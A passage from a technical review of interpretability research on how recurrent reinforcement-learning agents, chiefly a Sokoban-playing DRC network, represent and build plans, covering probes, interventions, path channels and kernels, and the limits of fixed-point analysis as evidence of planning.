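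The gap is widest for the agent arrows. In a later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these arrows matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The test on hard levels included moments when it was pushing one, whereas in the handmade levels the agent chose its route while walking toward the boxes. The probe also contributed to the gap. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed selected activations directly, without a probe, the success rate for agent moves rose to 53.2 per cent.

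How long the agent follows an imposed route seems to depend on how good the route is. On a level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened only on the first step, and the agent kept to the path they chose. On an almost empty level, they made it push a box along a detour for four steps. When they stopped intervening, it found a shorter route and took it. Jensen's trained networks likewise returned to the better of two routes after being perturbed, though the evidence here comes from a few illustrative levels.

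None of these tests shows the agent comparing routes by their value, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison without finding one. A probe on a whole layer recovered the network's forecast of future reward almost perfectly, but this may only reflect how many squares the agent still has to cross. Probes on single squares did not reveal separate values for different plans, and the researchers found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once. Arrows that replace one another could mean that the agent searches by trying alternative routes in turn, or that it repairs a single route.

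### Plans during pacing

The arrows also help explain why the agent sometimes walks in circles. If it paces to gain time to plan, its plan should be poor when a cycle begins and improve faster than usual during the cycle. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps in cycles with other steps taken equally far into a level. On hard levels, the box arrows had an F1 score of 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 elsewhere. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 points per step and the number of squares with an arrow grew by 2.03 per step, compared with 0.60 and 1.37 otherwise.

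The low starting score is a clearer result than the gains. A poor plan has more room to improve, so it might have improved just as quickly if the agent had walked straight ahead instead of cycling. The gains are also small compared with the initial gap of 17 points, since a six-step cycle would raise the score by only about six points.

Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action, which could test whether the agent paces to gain time or is merely indecisive. The penalty was 0.1 points for a move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for standing still, depending on the version. Agents stood still more when the penalty for it was lower, but the total number of steps they spent standing still or walking in cycles stayed about the same. That total should have risen if they had just been exploiting the lower penalty. Standing still evidently replaced much of the pacing,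 which supports the view that the agent paces to gain time. Some cycles remained and may be accidental. The share of levels solved also varied, from about 70 per cent down to 60.

### When the arrows appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with more readable arrows solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps, as did copies whose arrows improved more over the 15 extra ticks.

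We would expect this if the agent uses thinking time to improve the arrows. But many abilities develop early in training, so two can rise together without one causing the other. The measure also overstated the benefit of thinking time, because it counted the levels the agent solved only with thinking time without subtracting those it solved only without it. The interventions are better evidence that the arrows matter.

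### Another game, and a network without memory

Sokoban suits this kind of plan unusually well, because walls stay in place and boxes move only when the agent pushes them. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats the food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The original agent feature, which covers the rest of the episode, was barely readable there, as might be expected in a game where the agent has to visit nearly every square to finish a level.

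Bush and colleagues found that probes could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. To read the directions as well, the probes needed a three-by-three patch. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. In a conference talk, they describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon. The evidence is much weaker than for Sokoban, because they chose the feature after others had failed and report no interventions.

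They also examined a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory, trained on Sokoban. The box arrows became more readable up to about the tenth block, and the agent arrows up to about the sixteenth. In two of four example levels, the network had formed a successful plan by the tenth block. Interventions worked very well in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. This network may therefore use successive layers for some of the computation that the DRC performs over repeated ticks.

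Taufeeque and colleagues obtained a similar result with their own nine-block ResNet. A probe that read all its layers had an F1 score of 84.5 for the box arrows and predicted about 80 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. The arrows did not improve as the game went on, because the network computes them afresh at every step. This ResNet solved 59 per cent of the medium levels, compared with 77 per cent for the DRC.

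A network can therefore represent a long route, and apparently build it in stages, without recurrence. A non-recurrent network has no hidden state that could settle into an attractor between steps, so finding a plan with a probe does not imply that an attractor stores it. The DRC's recurrence lets it keep an unfinished route and continue computing it, whereas the ResNet would compute the same arrows every time it received the same board.

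## How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Probes can read a route from the DRC's memory, but they don't show how the network builds it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of the replicated DRC(3,3), the network that paces before difficult pushes, in *Interpreting learned search*. A later version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In their account, pieces of a route start at boxes and targets, grow toward each other, shrink back from obstacles and compete where they conflict.

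### Channels that store moves

Each of the DRC's three layers outputs 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels, each a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What activity on a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave it |
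| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave it |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If a box is on a square where a box-right channel is active, the agent will push it right from there.

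In some channels a strongly negative number marks a move, and many of the maps are a square or two out of line with the board. To correct the misalignment, the researchers tried shifts of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one that let a linear formula best predict the channel's activity from the current board and the future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activity, compared with 0.21 for a formula that used only the current board.

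Unlike the decoded arrows, the channels can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions. The DRC has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downward. Until the first box has passed, activity in a short-term right channel keeps the short-term down channel off, while a long-term channel holds the downward move. After the first box passes, the suppression ends and the downward move enters the short-term down channel.

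### Growing a route from both ends

A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies around each square. The kernels applied to the board image start the first pieces of a route. In a typical box-down channel, they activate squares just below a box and just above a target, so one piece begins at the box and another at the target.

Other kernels, inside the recurrent layers, extend these pieces. Along one row, and leaving out the LSTM's gates, a simplified version of the update for a box-right channel $R$ is

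$$R'(x) = R(x) + a\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) - S(x)$$

The weight $a$ extends a route forward from the box, and $b$ extends it backward from the target. $S$ is a stop signal from channels that mark walls, boxes and targets. Without it, activity would spread past the target or into a wall.

Take a corridor in which the agent has to push a box right from each of seven squares. The box starts on the first square and the target (T) lies just beyond the seventh. If each update extends a piece by one square, the route grows like this:

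```
start      > . . . . . >  T
update 1   > > . . . > >  T
update 2   > > > . > > >  T
update 3   > > > > > > >  T
```

The two pieces meet after three updates. A route growing only from the box would need six.

The real network can perform several such updates per tick because each layer applies its own kernels. Even so, on a 20-by-20 level, the activity spread only seven to ten squares from the box and the target in the first four steps, during which the network applied 36 layers.

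Turning kernels take a route round a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-right to box-down. They have smaller weights than straight kernels, so routes turn mainly where they can't continue straight. The conference version describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model because they encode how a push changes a box's position. They are only part of one because a push also requires the agent to be able to get behind the box.

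The network then turns the box's route into moves. One kernel copies the box-down route into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square, because the agent stands above a box that it pushes down. The agent channels also grow a route from the agent to the box. Four of the next-action channels pick out the move on the agent's square, and the other four spread it across the board for the final layer to read. After each move, the network uses the new image of the board to erase the part of the route that the agent has just completed.

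A network with fewer layers can continue this construction over later steps. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents inspired by the DRC that make only one pass through their layers per step. They probed a two-layer and a four-layer agent for their future moves. At first the probe recovered more future moves from the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps, and the two played almost equally well. Unfinished routes apparently do little harm if the network can complete them before a move that matters.

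### Backing out of a dead end

A route that grows one square at a time will sometimes run into a wall. The DRC can then remove the route with the same kernels that built it, because they pass on negative activity as well as positive. The DRC's output gate ranges from −1 to 1, rather than from 0 to 1 as in a standard LSTM, and can be strongly negative on a wall.

For example, suppose a route of three squares leads to a wall. Each square starts with an activity of 0.6, and the wall stays at −1. In each update, every square takes the average of its own activity and that of the next square toward the wall. The square beside the wall drops to −0.2 in the first update, the middle square turns negative in the third, and the farthest turns negative in the fifth, so the dead-end route is removed starting from the wall.

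Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a fork where it could go straight up or turn to the side. Straight extension is stronger than turning, so the route went up, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activity then spread back from the second wall and weakened the upward branch at the fork. The side branch became active and eventually met the route growing from the box. When the researchers made the activity at the second wall positive, the network kept the upward branch and planned a route through the wall.

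They also tested this on 512 levels, at moments when a square's path activity had fallen by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square's activity turned negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions. The test shows that negative activity erases neighbouring path activity, but they did not measure how often this leads the agent to a better route.

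A textbook backtracking search program records the forks it has passed. The DRC doesn't need this record because both branches start from the same square, and the weaker branch can recover when the stronger one fades.

### When two routes compete

Another mechanism selects between two routes that both reach the target. On each square, the short-term channels for one direction tend to reinforce themselves and inhibit those for the other directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so the network can keep a later move in memory while a different move is selected for now.

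The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were visible in the channels during the first step. Over the next two steps, the downward direction became dominant at the box's square and the other route faded. The self-reinforcing weights are larger for down than for right, which breaks the tie. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

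In another test, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the longer route won because its final stretch gave it stronger activity. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the shorter one won. The network thus seems to select the route that connects first and most strongly, without calculating its length. Shorter routes usually win because they take fewer updates to complete.

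### How much the mechanism explains

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from step to step by removing the channels' long-term memory. At a given step, they replaced the values of a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty hidden state. The channels could still respond to the recent board, but they lost all older information.

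| Channels losing their older memory | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

These falls are relative to the intact network. If that network solves 76.6 per cent of medium levels, as in the earlier tests, it would solve about 32 per cent without the path channels' memory and about 69 per cent without the other channels' memory. The random group rules out the simple explanation that removing 59 channels does more damage than removing 37. The other channels are still useful, and some of the unlabelled ones seem to matter more on difficult levels.

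The labels can also be used to control the agent fairly reliably. The researchers edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action, and counted a trial as a success if any alternative action worked. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded in 88.1 per cent of cases, and editing the box channels alone succeeded in 86.3 per cent. The fair comparison for the box channels is the earlier box probe, which achieved 82.5 per cent on the same kind of measure. Editing the next-action channels succeeded in about 99 per cent of cases, which is less surprising because they feed almost directly into the choice of move.

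Four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starts developed similar structure. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels in each that predicted box or agent movements well, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar straight-extension kernels, and most had the pattern of self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition. This supports the claim that training tends to produce these parts, although the comparison covers only channels and kernels and does not repeat the interventions.

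In the original network, the competitive pattern appeared early, after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. The researchers measured it with

$$W = \frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

where $s$ is the average weight from a direction to itself and $c$ the average weight to other directions. $W$ rose sharply from −1 to +1. But $W$ equals +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ negative, however small they are, so the jump dates the change of sign and not the point at which competition became strong. Both weights continued to grow afterwards.

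The clear extension patterns are averages over many kernels, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that most individual box-down kernels do not show the ideal pattern. They also can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

Part of the difficulty may be that the network builds a route for each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after several pushes. The earlier paper by Taufeeque and colleagues describes a failure that this would explain. In one level, the agent puts a box on a target, removes it to make way for a second box, and repeats the exchange indefinitely. Each box has a sensible route, but both routes lead to the same target. Such failures are rare, so the network must usually resolve these conflicts somehow.

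### Larger boards

Convolutions work on boards of any size, so the same kernels should build longer routes than they did in training. In tests of this, a simple readout replaced the final layer and chose the same action as the original layer 77.9 per cent of the time. With this readout, the network solved 64 of 484 human-made levels with both sides longer than ten squares, compared with 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size. The larger levels may also be harder in other ways, and some failures may come from the readout.

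Zig-zag levels isolate the effect of distance. The agent has to push boxes from one side of the board to the other through a series of long vertical lanes, which is repetitive but involves no difficult choices. The network solved every such level up to 15 by 15 and failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The 2025 paper traces failures on larger levels to path activity that fades as the route grows. On a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, the route could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Extra thinking time doesn't help if the activity fades out before the two pieces of the route meet. As a rough illustration, if activity shrank to 85 per cent of its strength with every square, about 20 per cent would remain after 10 squares and 9 per cent after 15.

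Based on this diagnosis, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining the network. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and dead-end levels up to 40 by 40. In the illustration, the factor per square would rise from 0.85 to 1.02, so the activity would no longer fade.

The paper's main text reports that scaling the kernels by 1.4 solved the 40-by-40 level, but an appendix gives the scale as 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity on other squares. The appendix's version is easier to explain. At 1.4, the factor in the illustration would be 1.19, and activity would grow almost sixfold over ten squares if the gates didn't limit it. Wrong routes would then be as hard to erase as right ones.

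The repair is good evidence that fading activity limits the length of a route, because a change based on this explanation improved the network. It is weaker evidence that the path channels alone build the plan, because scaling only their kernels helped less than scaling all the kernels that update the hidden state.

### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search, partly because they had found no evidence that it holds several plans at once. But in 2025, four of them published a paper with "learned search" in its title.

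Two routes can be active at once, at least in the level designed to produce them, and one suppresses the other. Later evidence supersedes the earlier evidence on this point, because the 2024 probes were poorly suited to finding it. They assigned each square a single direction, and their training data left out the first five steps of every episode, when the plan is still forming. In the two-route level, one route had already suppressed the other by the end of those steps.

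The papers differ less on how the network evaluates plans. The 2024 paper looked for a number that represents the value of each plan and did not find one, and the 2025 paper doesn't report one. The 2025 paper argues that the strength of activity along a route works like a value, because it determines which pieces survive. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, call this strength "sort of a value function". The qualification is fair because a value function normally estimates future reward, whereas this activity also depends on how straight a route is and how soon it connects.

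Whether the mechanism counts as search therefore depends partly on what counts as evaluation. The 2024 definition allows partial plans and rough evaluation, so under it the dead-end level is good evidence that the network searches for a box's route. One branch fails because it leads into a wall, and that failure causes another branch to replace it. The two-route level adds direct competition between routes. Someone who requires the network to estimate the reward of each complete plan would still say that it doesn't search.

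Searching for a route also accomplishes less than searching for a solution. The search algorithm A\* examines arrangements of the agent and all four boxes, so it can compare orders of pushing them. The DRC's known kernels compare paths across the board for one box at a time. This could explain why the DRC's thinking time has little relation to A\*'s workload. The hard part of many levels is choosing the order of the pushes, and nobody has yet found kernels that compare complete orders.

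### The mechanism as a dynamical system

Taufeeque and colleagues explain the network through its weights and do not analyse its attractors. But their findings suggest a dynamical interpretation, in which extension is a transient wave and competition resembles a choice between attractors.

In the seven-square corridor, two fronts of activity travel toward each other and stop when they meet. Further updates then change nothing, so the completed route is a fixed point of the simplified rule. A route grown from one end would reach the same fixed point in six updates instead of three, so telling the two processes apart requires observing the activity as it spreads.

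Competition is different because two outcomes are possible. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activity of two directions on the same square, and let each reinforce itself and inhibit the other:

$$a' = \sigma(4a - 4b), \qquad b' = \sigma(4b - 4a), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference $d = a - b$ then follows

$$d' = \tanh(2d)$$

This is the one-unit network from the introduction to fixed points. It has attractors at ±0.957, one for each direction, and an unstable point at 0, where the two directions tie. If $a$ starts at 0.55 and $b$ at 0.45, the difference grows from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. Setting the inhibitory weights to zero gives $a' = \sigma(4a)$ and $b' = \sigma(4b)$, and both directions settle at 0.98. This matches what happened when the researchers removed the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels.

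The model also suggests how a dead end could overturn a choice the network has already made. A steady signal $x$ against one direction changes the rule to $d' = \tanh(2d + x)$. Once $x$ exceeds about 0.533, the attractor for that direction disappears and the state moves to the other attractor. The real network may work differently, because its competing routes span many squares and the losing route might fade without ever having been a stable state.

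No published study appears to have tested this interpretation with a fixed-point analysis of a DRC. The 2024 paper has an appendix on "bistable and unstable plans", which reports the agent's behaviour and the effect of interventions but no search for stable states. The 2025 paper describes the effective value of a plan as the result of an equilibrium but does not calculate that equilibrium.

The closest analyses concern other networks. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a Sokoban policy that applies the same block repeatedly and is designed to approach a fixed point before each move. In episodes it solved, the average number of repetitions rose from 6 to more than 10 as the number of remaining pushes rose from 1 to 19. Between the first and the sixteenth repetition, a probe's accuracy in predicting the next push of an optimal solution rose from 50 to 75 per cent,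 but its accuracy for the sixteenth push rose only from 27 to 30 per cent. Further repetitions therefore mostly improved the early part of the plan. The policy stops when its action probabilities stop changing much, so its hidden state may still be changing. It also carries no memory between steps. The study includes a DRC(3,3) only for comparison, with its memory between steps removed, and does not examine that network's fixed points.

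*HRM-Agent* (2025) studies a different recurrent agent in mazes with doors that open and close. The paper tracks the agent's hidden state as it converges to a final value, and interprets this convergence as the agent building a path to the goal. A network can also solve a maze without its hidden state settling at a single point. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* describes a maze solver whose hidden state sometimes jumped between two points, or between two separate loops, while its answer stayed correct.

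An analysis of the DRC could begin with the two-route level, holding the board image constant as it is during a long series of thinking steps. The search would have to cover both parts of the LSTM's memory, the cell state and the layers' outputs. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by about 21 per cent. When they did the same to the outputs, the network solved no levels. If competition is a choice between attractors, the search should find a stable state for each route and a saddle between them. Removing the kernels between box-down and box-right should then replace these with a stable state in which both routes are active.

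## Can fixed points alone show planning?

Suppose someone ran this analysis on the DRC and found the two stable states and the saddle. That would be good evidence that the network chooses a route by settling into one of two attractors. To conclude that the network plans, one would need an argument with four premises:

1. Under the inputs the agent meets, its hidden state settles at certain states or lingers near them.
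2. These states represent actions or places still to come.
3. Which state the network settles on depends on the predicted consequences of the alternatives.
4. The agent's behaviour follows from the state it reaches.

Fixed-point analysis supports only the claim about settling. A fixed point is a list of activations, and the mathematics is the same whether they encode a route, a running total or the posture of a robot standing still. Researchers need probes to learn what the activations represent, and they need to compare the probes' results with what the current observation alone could predict. They also need interventions to learn whether the activations control behaviour. Dependence on predicted consequences is the hardest claim to establish. Researchers have to change something distant, such as a door near the exit, and check whether the settled state and the first move change too. Finding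 a transition model in the weights, as Jensen's team did, adds to the evidence.

The corridor agent meets every condition except the one about consequences. It stores its upcoming turn in a stable memory and then makes that turn, but it never predicts where the turn leads.

Settling is also common, even in untrained networks. An agent's hidden state could therefore stop changing during thinking steps without having computed anything useful.

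Planning also doesn't require the hidden state to settle at a fixed point. An agent could predict the results of several routes, choose one and follow it while its hidden state keeps changing. Fixed points are therefore evidence about how a network holds a plan, if it has one.

### Two networks with the same stable states

A small example shows what a fixed-point search can't distinguish. An agent at S wants to reach G and can go through A or through B:

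```
    A
  /   \
S       G
  \   /
    B
```

Two networks each have a unit for A and a unit for B. Let $d$ be the activity of the A unit minus that of the B unit, so a positive $d$ means going through A.

The first network stores both routes as memories, in the manner of a Hopfield network. Khona and Fiete explain that in such a network, units that are active together in a stored pattern excite each other and inhibit the rest, which turns the patterns into attractors. With one unit per route, this gives the competition described in the previous section:

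$$d' = \tanh(2d)$$

The second network also knows which places connect, and it receives the reward at G as an input:

$$d' = \tanh\big(2d + r\,(w_A - w_B)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $w_A$ is 1 if the way from A to G is open and 0 if it is closed, and $w_B$ is defined similarly for B. So the reward supports a route only if that route leads to it.

When both ways are open, $w_A - w_B$ is 0 and the two networks' updates are identical. Both therefore have attractors at ±0.957 and an unstable fixed point at 0, with the same Jacobians and basins, so no analysis of the dynamics under this input could tell them apart.

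Suppose both networks have settled on A, the reward is set to 1, and a signal then indicates that the way from A to G has closed. The first network has no connection that carries this signal, so its state stays at 0.957 and the agent still goes to A, where the way to G is closed. In the second network the update becomes $\tanh(2d - 1)$, which has only one fixed point, at −0.995. Its state goes from 0.957 to 0.72, 0.42, −0.16, −0.87 and −0.99, so the agent goes through B.

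Even this response could come from a learned reflex. A third network could follow $d' = \tanh(2d - s)$, where $s$ is 1 when A–G is closed and 0 otherwise. It would switch to B in exactly the same way without representing that A once led to a reward. Changing the reward as well as the door separates the three:

| A–G | Reward at G | Stored routes | Linked places | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
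| Closed | 1 | A or B | B | B |
| Closed | 0 | A or B | A or B | B |
| Closed | −1 | A or B | A | B |

The entries are the routes that remain stable. In the last row, G carries a penalty, so the network with linked places settles on the route that no longer leads to G. The reflex network still heads for B and incurs the penalty. This is a small example of outcome devaluation, and an agent that always found a reward at G in training would have had no reason to learn to act differently when G carries a penalty.

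With so few doors and rewards, a network could also memorise the right answer to every combination. This is implausible in larger environments. The four-by-four grids used by Jensen's team have 24 possible passages, each open or closed, which gives nearly 17 million combinations. The team's networks did well in mazes that changed on every trial. This is much better evidence that they computed routes than the stability of any state.

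### Does the task determine the dynamics?

Fixed points would be more informative if each kind of computation had its own arrangement of them. The best evidence for this comes from Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, adding up one of two signals, and producing a sine wave of a requested frequency. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, size, penalty on large weights, and random initialization.

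To compare the networks' dynamics, they turned the fixed points of each flip-flop network into a graph, with arrows showing how likely the state was to move from one point to another. The graphs were very similar across architectures, although the shapes traced by the hidden states differed. Comparing those shapes could be misleading. In one example, the activity of a trained network correlated more strongly with that of two untrained networks than with that of a trained network using a different activation function.

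The method could compare only graphs with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded networks that did not have the most common number. They discarded fewer than 10 per cent of the networks, so the regularity is real for these tasks, but those networks were the most likely to depart from it.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety. Their simplest network has two units, whose state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 copies from random weights and found three qualitatively different solutions. One network had a stable fixed point near the target, another had a limit cycle passing near it, and in a third the state passed through the target at the right time and then decayed to zero. A fixed-point search would find an attractor near the target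 only in the first.

The researchers found similar variety in larger networks. In one task, a network receives two pulses and has to produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks used the same path through the hidden state for both intervals, in effect starting a countdown at the first pulse. Such a network could respond before a late second pulse arrived. Another network entered a limit cycle while it waited. Four solution types covered 93 per cent of the 400 networks. Some differences appeared only when the researchers tested intervals outside the training range.

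Turner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to the choice of tasks and their own use of unexpected inputs. When they examined one of the earlier tasks, adding up one of two signals, the networks differed only in degree. They conjecture that tasks requiring an informative output at every moment constrain the dynamics more than tasks that require one only at the end. If so, the dynamics of planning can vary widely between agents, because training scores an agent's moves and not the computation that precedes them.

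Fixed points would not be a signature of planning even if they were universal, meaning that every network that solves a task had the same ones. Universality would make fixed points easier to predict, but they would reflect what the task requires the network to remember. A network that recalls a route and one that works it out both have to remember it, so they could share the same attractors. If solutions vary, a network without the expected attractors may still plan.

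In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to measure when networks learn similar solutions. Networks trained on harder versions of a task had more similar dynamics but less similar weights, while larger networks were more alike in both. Networks whose internal features changed more during training also had more similar dynamics, but they varied more in how they handled trials longer than those in training, perhaps because they had overfitted. Similar dynamics on familiar inputs therefore do not guarantee similar behaviour on new ones, as the closed-door example also shows.

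Different solutions to the same task may still share some structure. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that networks trained to remember an angle found different solutions, but all had a slow manifold, a surface on which the hidden state drifts slowly. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, one group of units kept much the same role across training runs while other parts of the solution changed. Analysing several independently trained agents is therefore a basic precaution, since studying only one can't show which features are accidents of its training.

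### When two systems compute in the same way

Comparisons like these need a definition of "the same dynamics". Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, use topological conjugacy. Two systems with updates $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling $h$ of their states satisfies

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

Updating and then relabelling with $h$ must give the same result as relabelling and then updating. The usual definition also requires $h$ and its inverse to be continuous. For example, halving a Celsius temperature is conjugate to halving a Fahrenheit temperature's distance from 32. The first rule turns 20 into 10 and then 5, and the second turns 68 into 50 and then 41, which are the same temperatures in Fahrenheit.

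Huang and colleagues measured similarity with Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). For each network, DSA fits a matrix that predicts the network's next activity from its recent activity, then looks for a rotation or reflection that makes the two matrices match. Godara and colleagues show that DSA can make different systems look alike, because some rotations correspond to no relabelling of states, and can also make equivalent systems look different, because some valid relabellings are not rotations.

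In one test, they rewrote a simple system that shrinks toward a point in increasingly distorted coordinates. The DSA distance between the two versions, adjusted for matrix size, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the system itself had not changed. Their own measure, which considers only valid relabellings, stayed below about 0.08. However, they had specified which family of relabellings to search, and nobody would know this for a trained agent. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster method that also aims to estimate conjugacy, but greater speed does not determine which relabellings to allow.

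Even a perfect test of conjugacy would fail on the two networks in the route example if both ways stayed open, because their updates are then identical. For networks with inputs, a more suitable requirement is that one relabelling work for every input:

$$h(f_u(x)) = g_u(h(x)) \quad \text{for all inputs } u$$

The networks fail this requirement when A–G closes. One then has three fixed points and the other has one, so no one-to-one relabelling can match them. The choice of inputs therefore matters at least as much as the choice of similarity measure.

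### Plans that a fixed-point search misses

A recurrent network can hold a memory without a stable state. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) first trained an ordinary network on a task, then trained a second one with a penalty if its activity could predict that of the first. On the three-bit flip-flop task, one of the resulting networks had no stable fixed point at any of the eight memories. It stored the bits in oscillating activity, which introduced slight errors into its output. On the task of remembering an angle, the ring of fixed points disappeared and the direction that encoded the angle kept rotating.

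Linear probes can also fail on such networks. When one network had to add up one of two signals, a linear decoder could no longer accurately identify the relevant signal, but a nonlinear decoder could. A researcher who found no attractor and got a poor score from a linear probe might conclude that the network had not stored which signal was relevant, even though the network was using that information.

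When the same researchers trained 40 networks normally on the signal-adding task, all 40 developed the usual line attractors instead of these solutions. The study shows that a missing attractor doesn't rule out memory, but leaves open how often trained agents remember without one.

*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses linear networks that have to reproduce a number after a delay. If large weights are penalised, the best network holds the number in one persistent direction. If activity is penalised, the best network passes a weak signal along a chain of units and amplifies it just before the answer is due. Amplification also makes the network sensitive to noise, so noisy conditions favour more persistent activity.

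A chain of three units shows how such a memory can escape both a fixed-point search and a plot of the activity:

$$x_1' = 0, \qquad x_2' = 10x_1, \qquad x_3' = 10x_2$$

If the first unit starts at 0.01 or −0.01, the third reaches 1 or −1 two steps later, and then the signal disappears. The only fixed point is zero and every eigenvalue is zero, so by the formula for time constants the network would seem to have no lasting memory. The third unit accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in activity, measured by squared size. But adding 0.01 to the first unit at the start changes the answer by 1, while adding it to the third has no effect. A plot of the directions with the most variation would therefore hide the first unit, which has the most influence on the answer. Qian and Pehlevan found the same separation between variation and influence in their activity-efficient networks.

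A whole plan can be stored in this way. Suppose a network holds its next three moves in a queue, and each step removes the first and shifts the others forward. The state changes at every step while any moves remain, so the only fixed point is the empty queue. The state can also represent one place at a time, so that the plan is the sequence of states. In *REMI* (2025), a model of navigation in the brain, a planning network updates its representation of position step by step toward a goal. A search for fixed points would probably find at most the goal and miss the route.

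Even when a network settles, the stable state may exist only under the right input. The hand-built spacetime attractor in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* loses its path when the reward input goes to zero, so a search with all inputs at zero would miss the path. The usual conditions for calling a state an attractor are hard to apply here. Khona and Fiete allow constant inputs to a brain circuit only if they do not favour some of the supposed attractor states over others, but a reward input is useful to a planner because it favours some routes. Researchers therefore have to study the stable states as a function of the reward.

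Finally, the search itself may fail. Smith and colleagues note that linearising around fixed points has a good record but is not guaranteed to work. A strict cutoff can also exclude slow points like those that Haputhanthri and colleagues found. A negative result is therefore weak evidence unless the search covered a wide range of inputs, starting states and cutoffs.

### What a probe misses

Fixed points are still worth analyzing alongside probes and interventions, because a probe usually shows which route the network represents now, but not how stable that representation is, what it would take to change it, or where the state would go next.

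Suppose the route from A to G in the network with linked places becomes difficult, so that only half the reward counts for it. Then $w_A$ is 0.5, and with a reward of 1 the update is $\tanh(2d - 0.5)$. A network that starts at $d = 0$, with no choice made, now goes to B. A network already settled on A moves only from $d = 0.957$ to $0.802$ and stays there, even though B is better.

In the second case, a probe for the route would read A, but the fixed points show that the change has affected the network. The unstable point has moved from 0 to 0.585, so B's basin has grown, although the network's state is still on A's side. Any push that takes the state below 0.585 will send it to B. If A–G closes completely, the attractor for A disappears and the network switches without a push. Reopening A–G does not return the network to A, because B is stable when both ways are open, and this dependence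 on history is what commitment to a route means in dynamical terms.

The analysis also predicts how long a choice should take. When both routes are open, a network that starts at $d = 0.3$ takes three updates to pass $d = 0.9$, while one that starts at $d = 0.01$ takes eight. If an agent chooses by this kind of competition, it should need the most thinking time when the routes are closely matched. A probe applied only to the final state would not detect this difference in timing.

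The push test by Jensen's team shows what dynamical analysis can add to probing. During a strong push, a probe would have given similar results for the hand-built and trained networks. Only their different responses after the push ended revealed that the hand-built network had a second attractor that could trap it.

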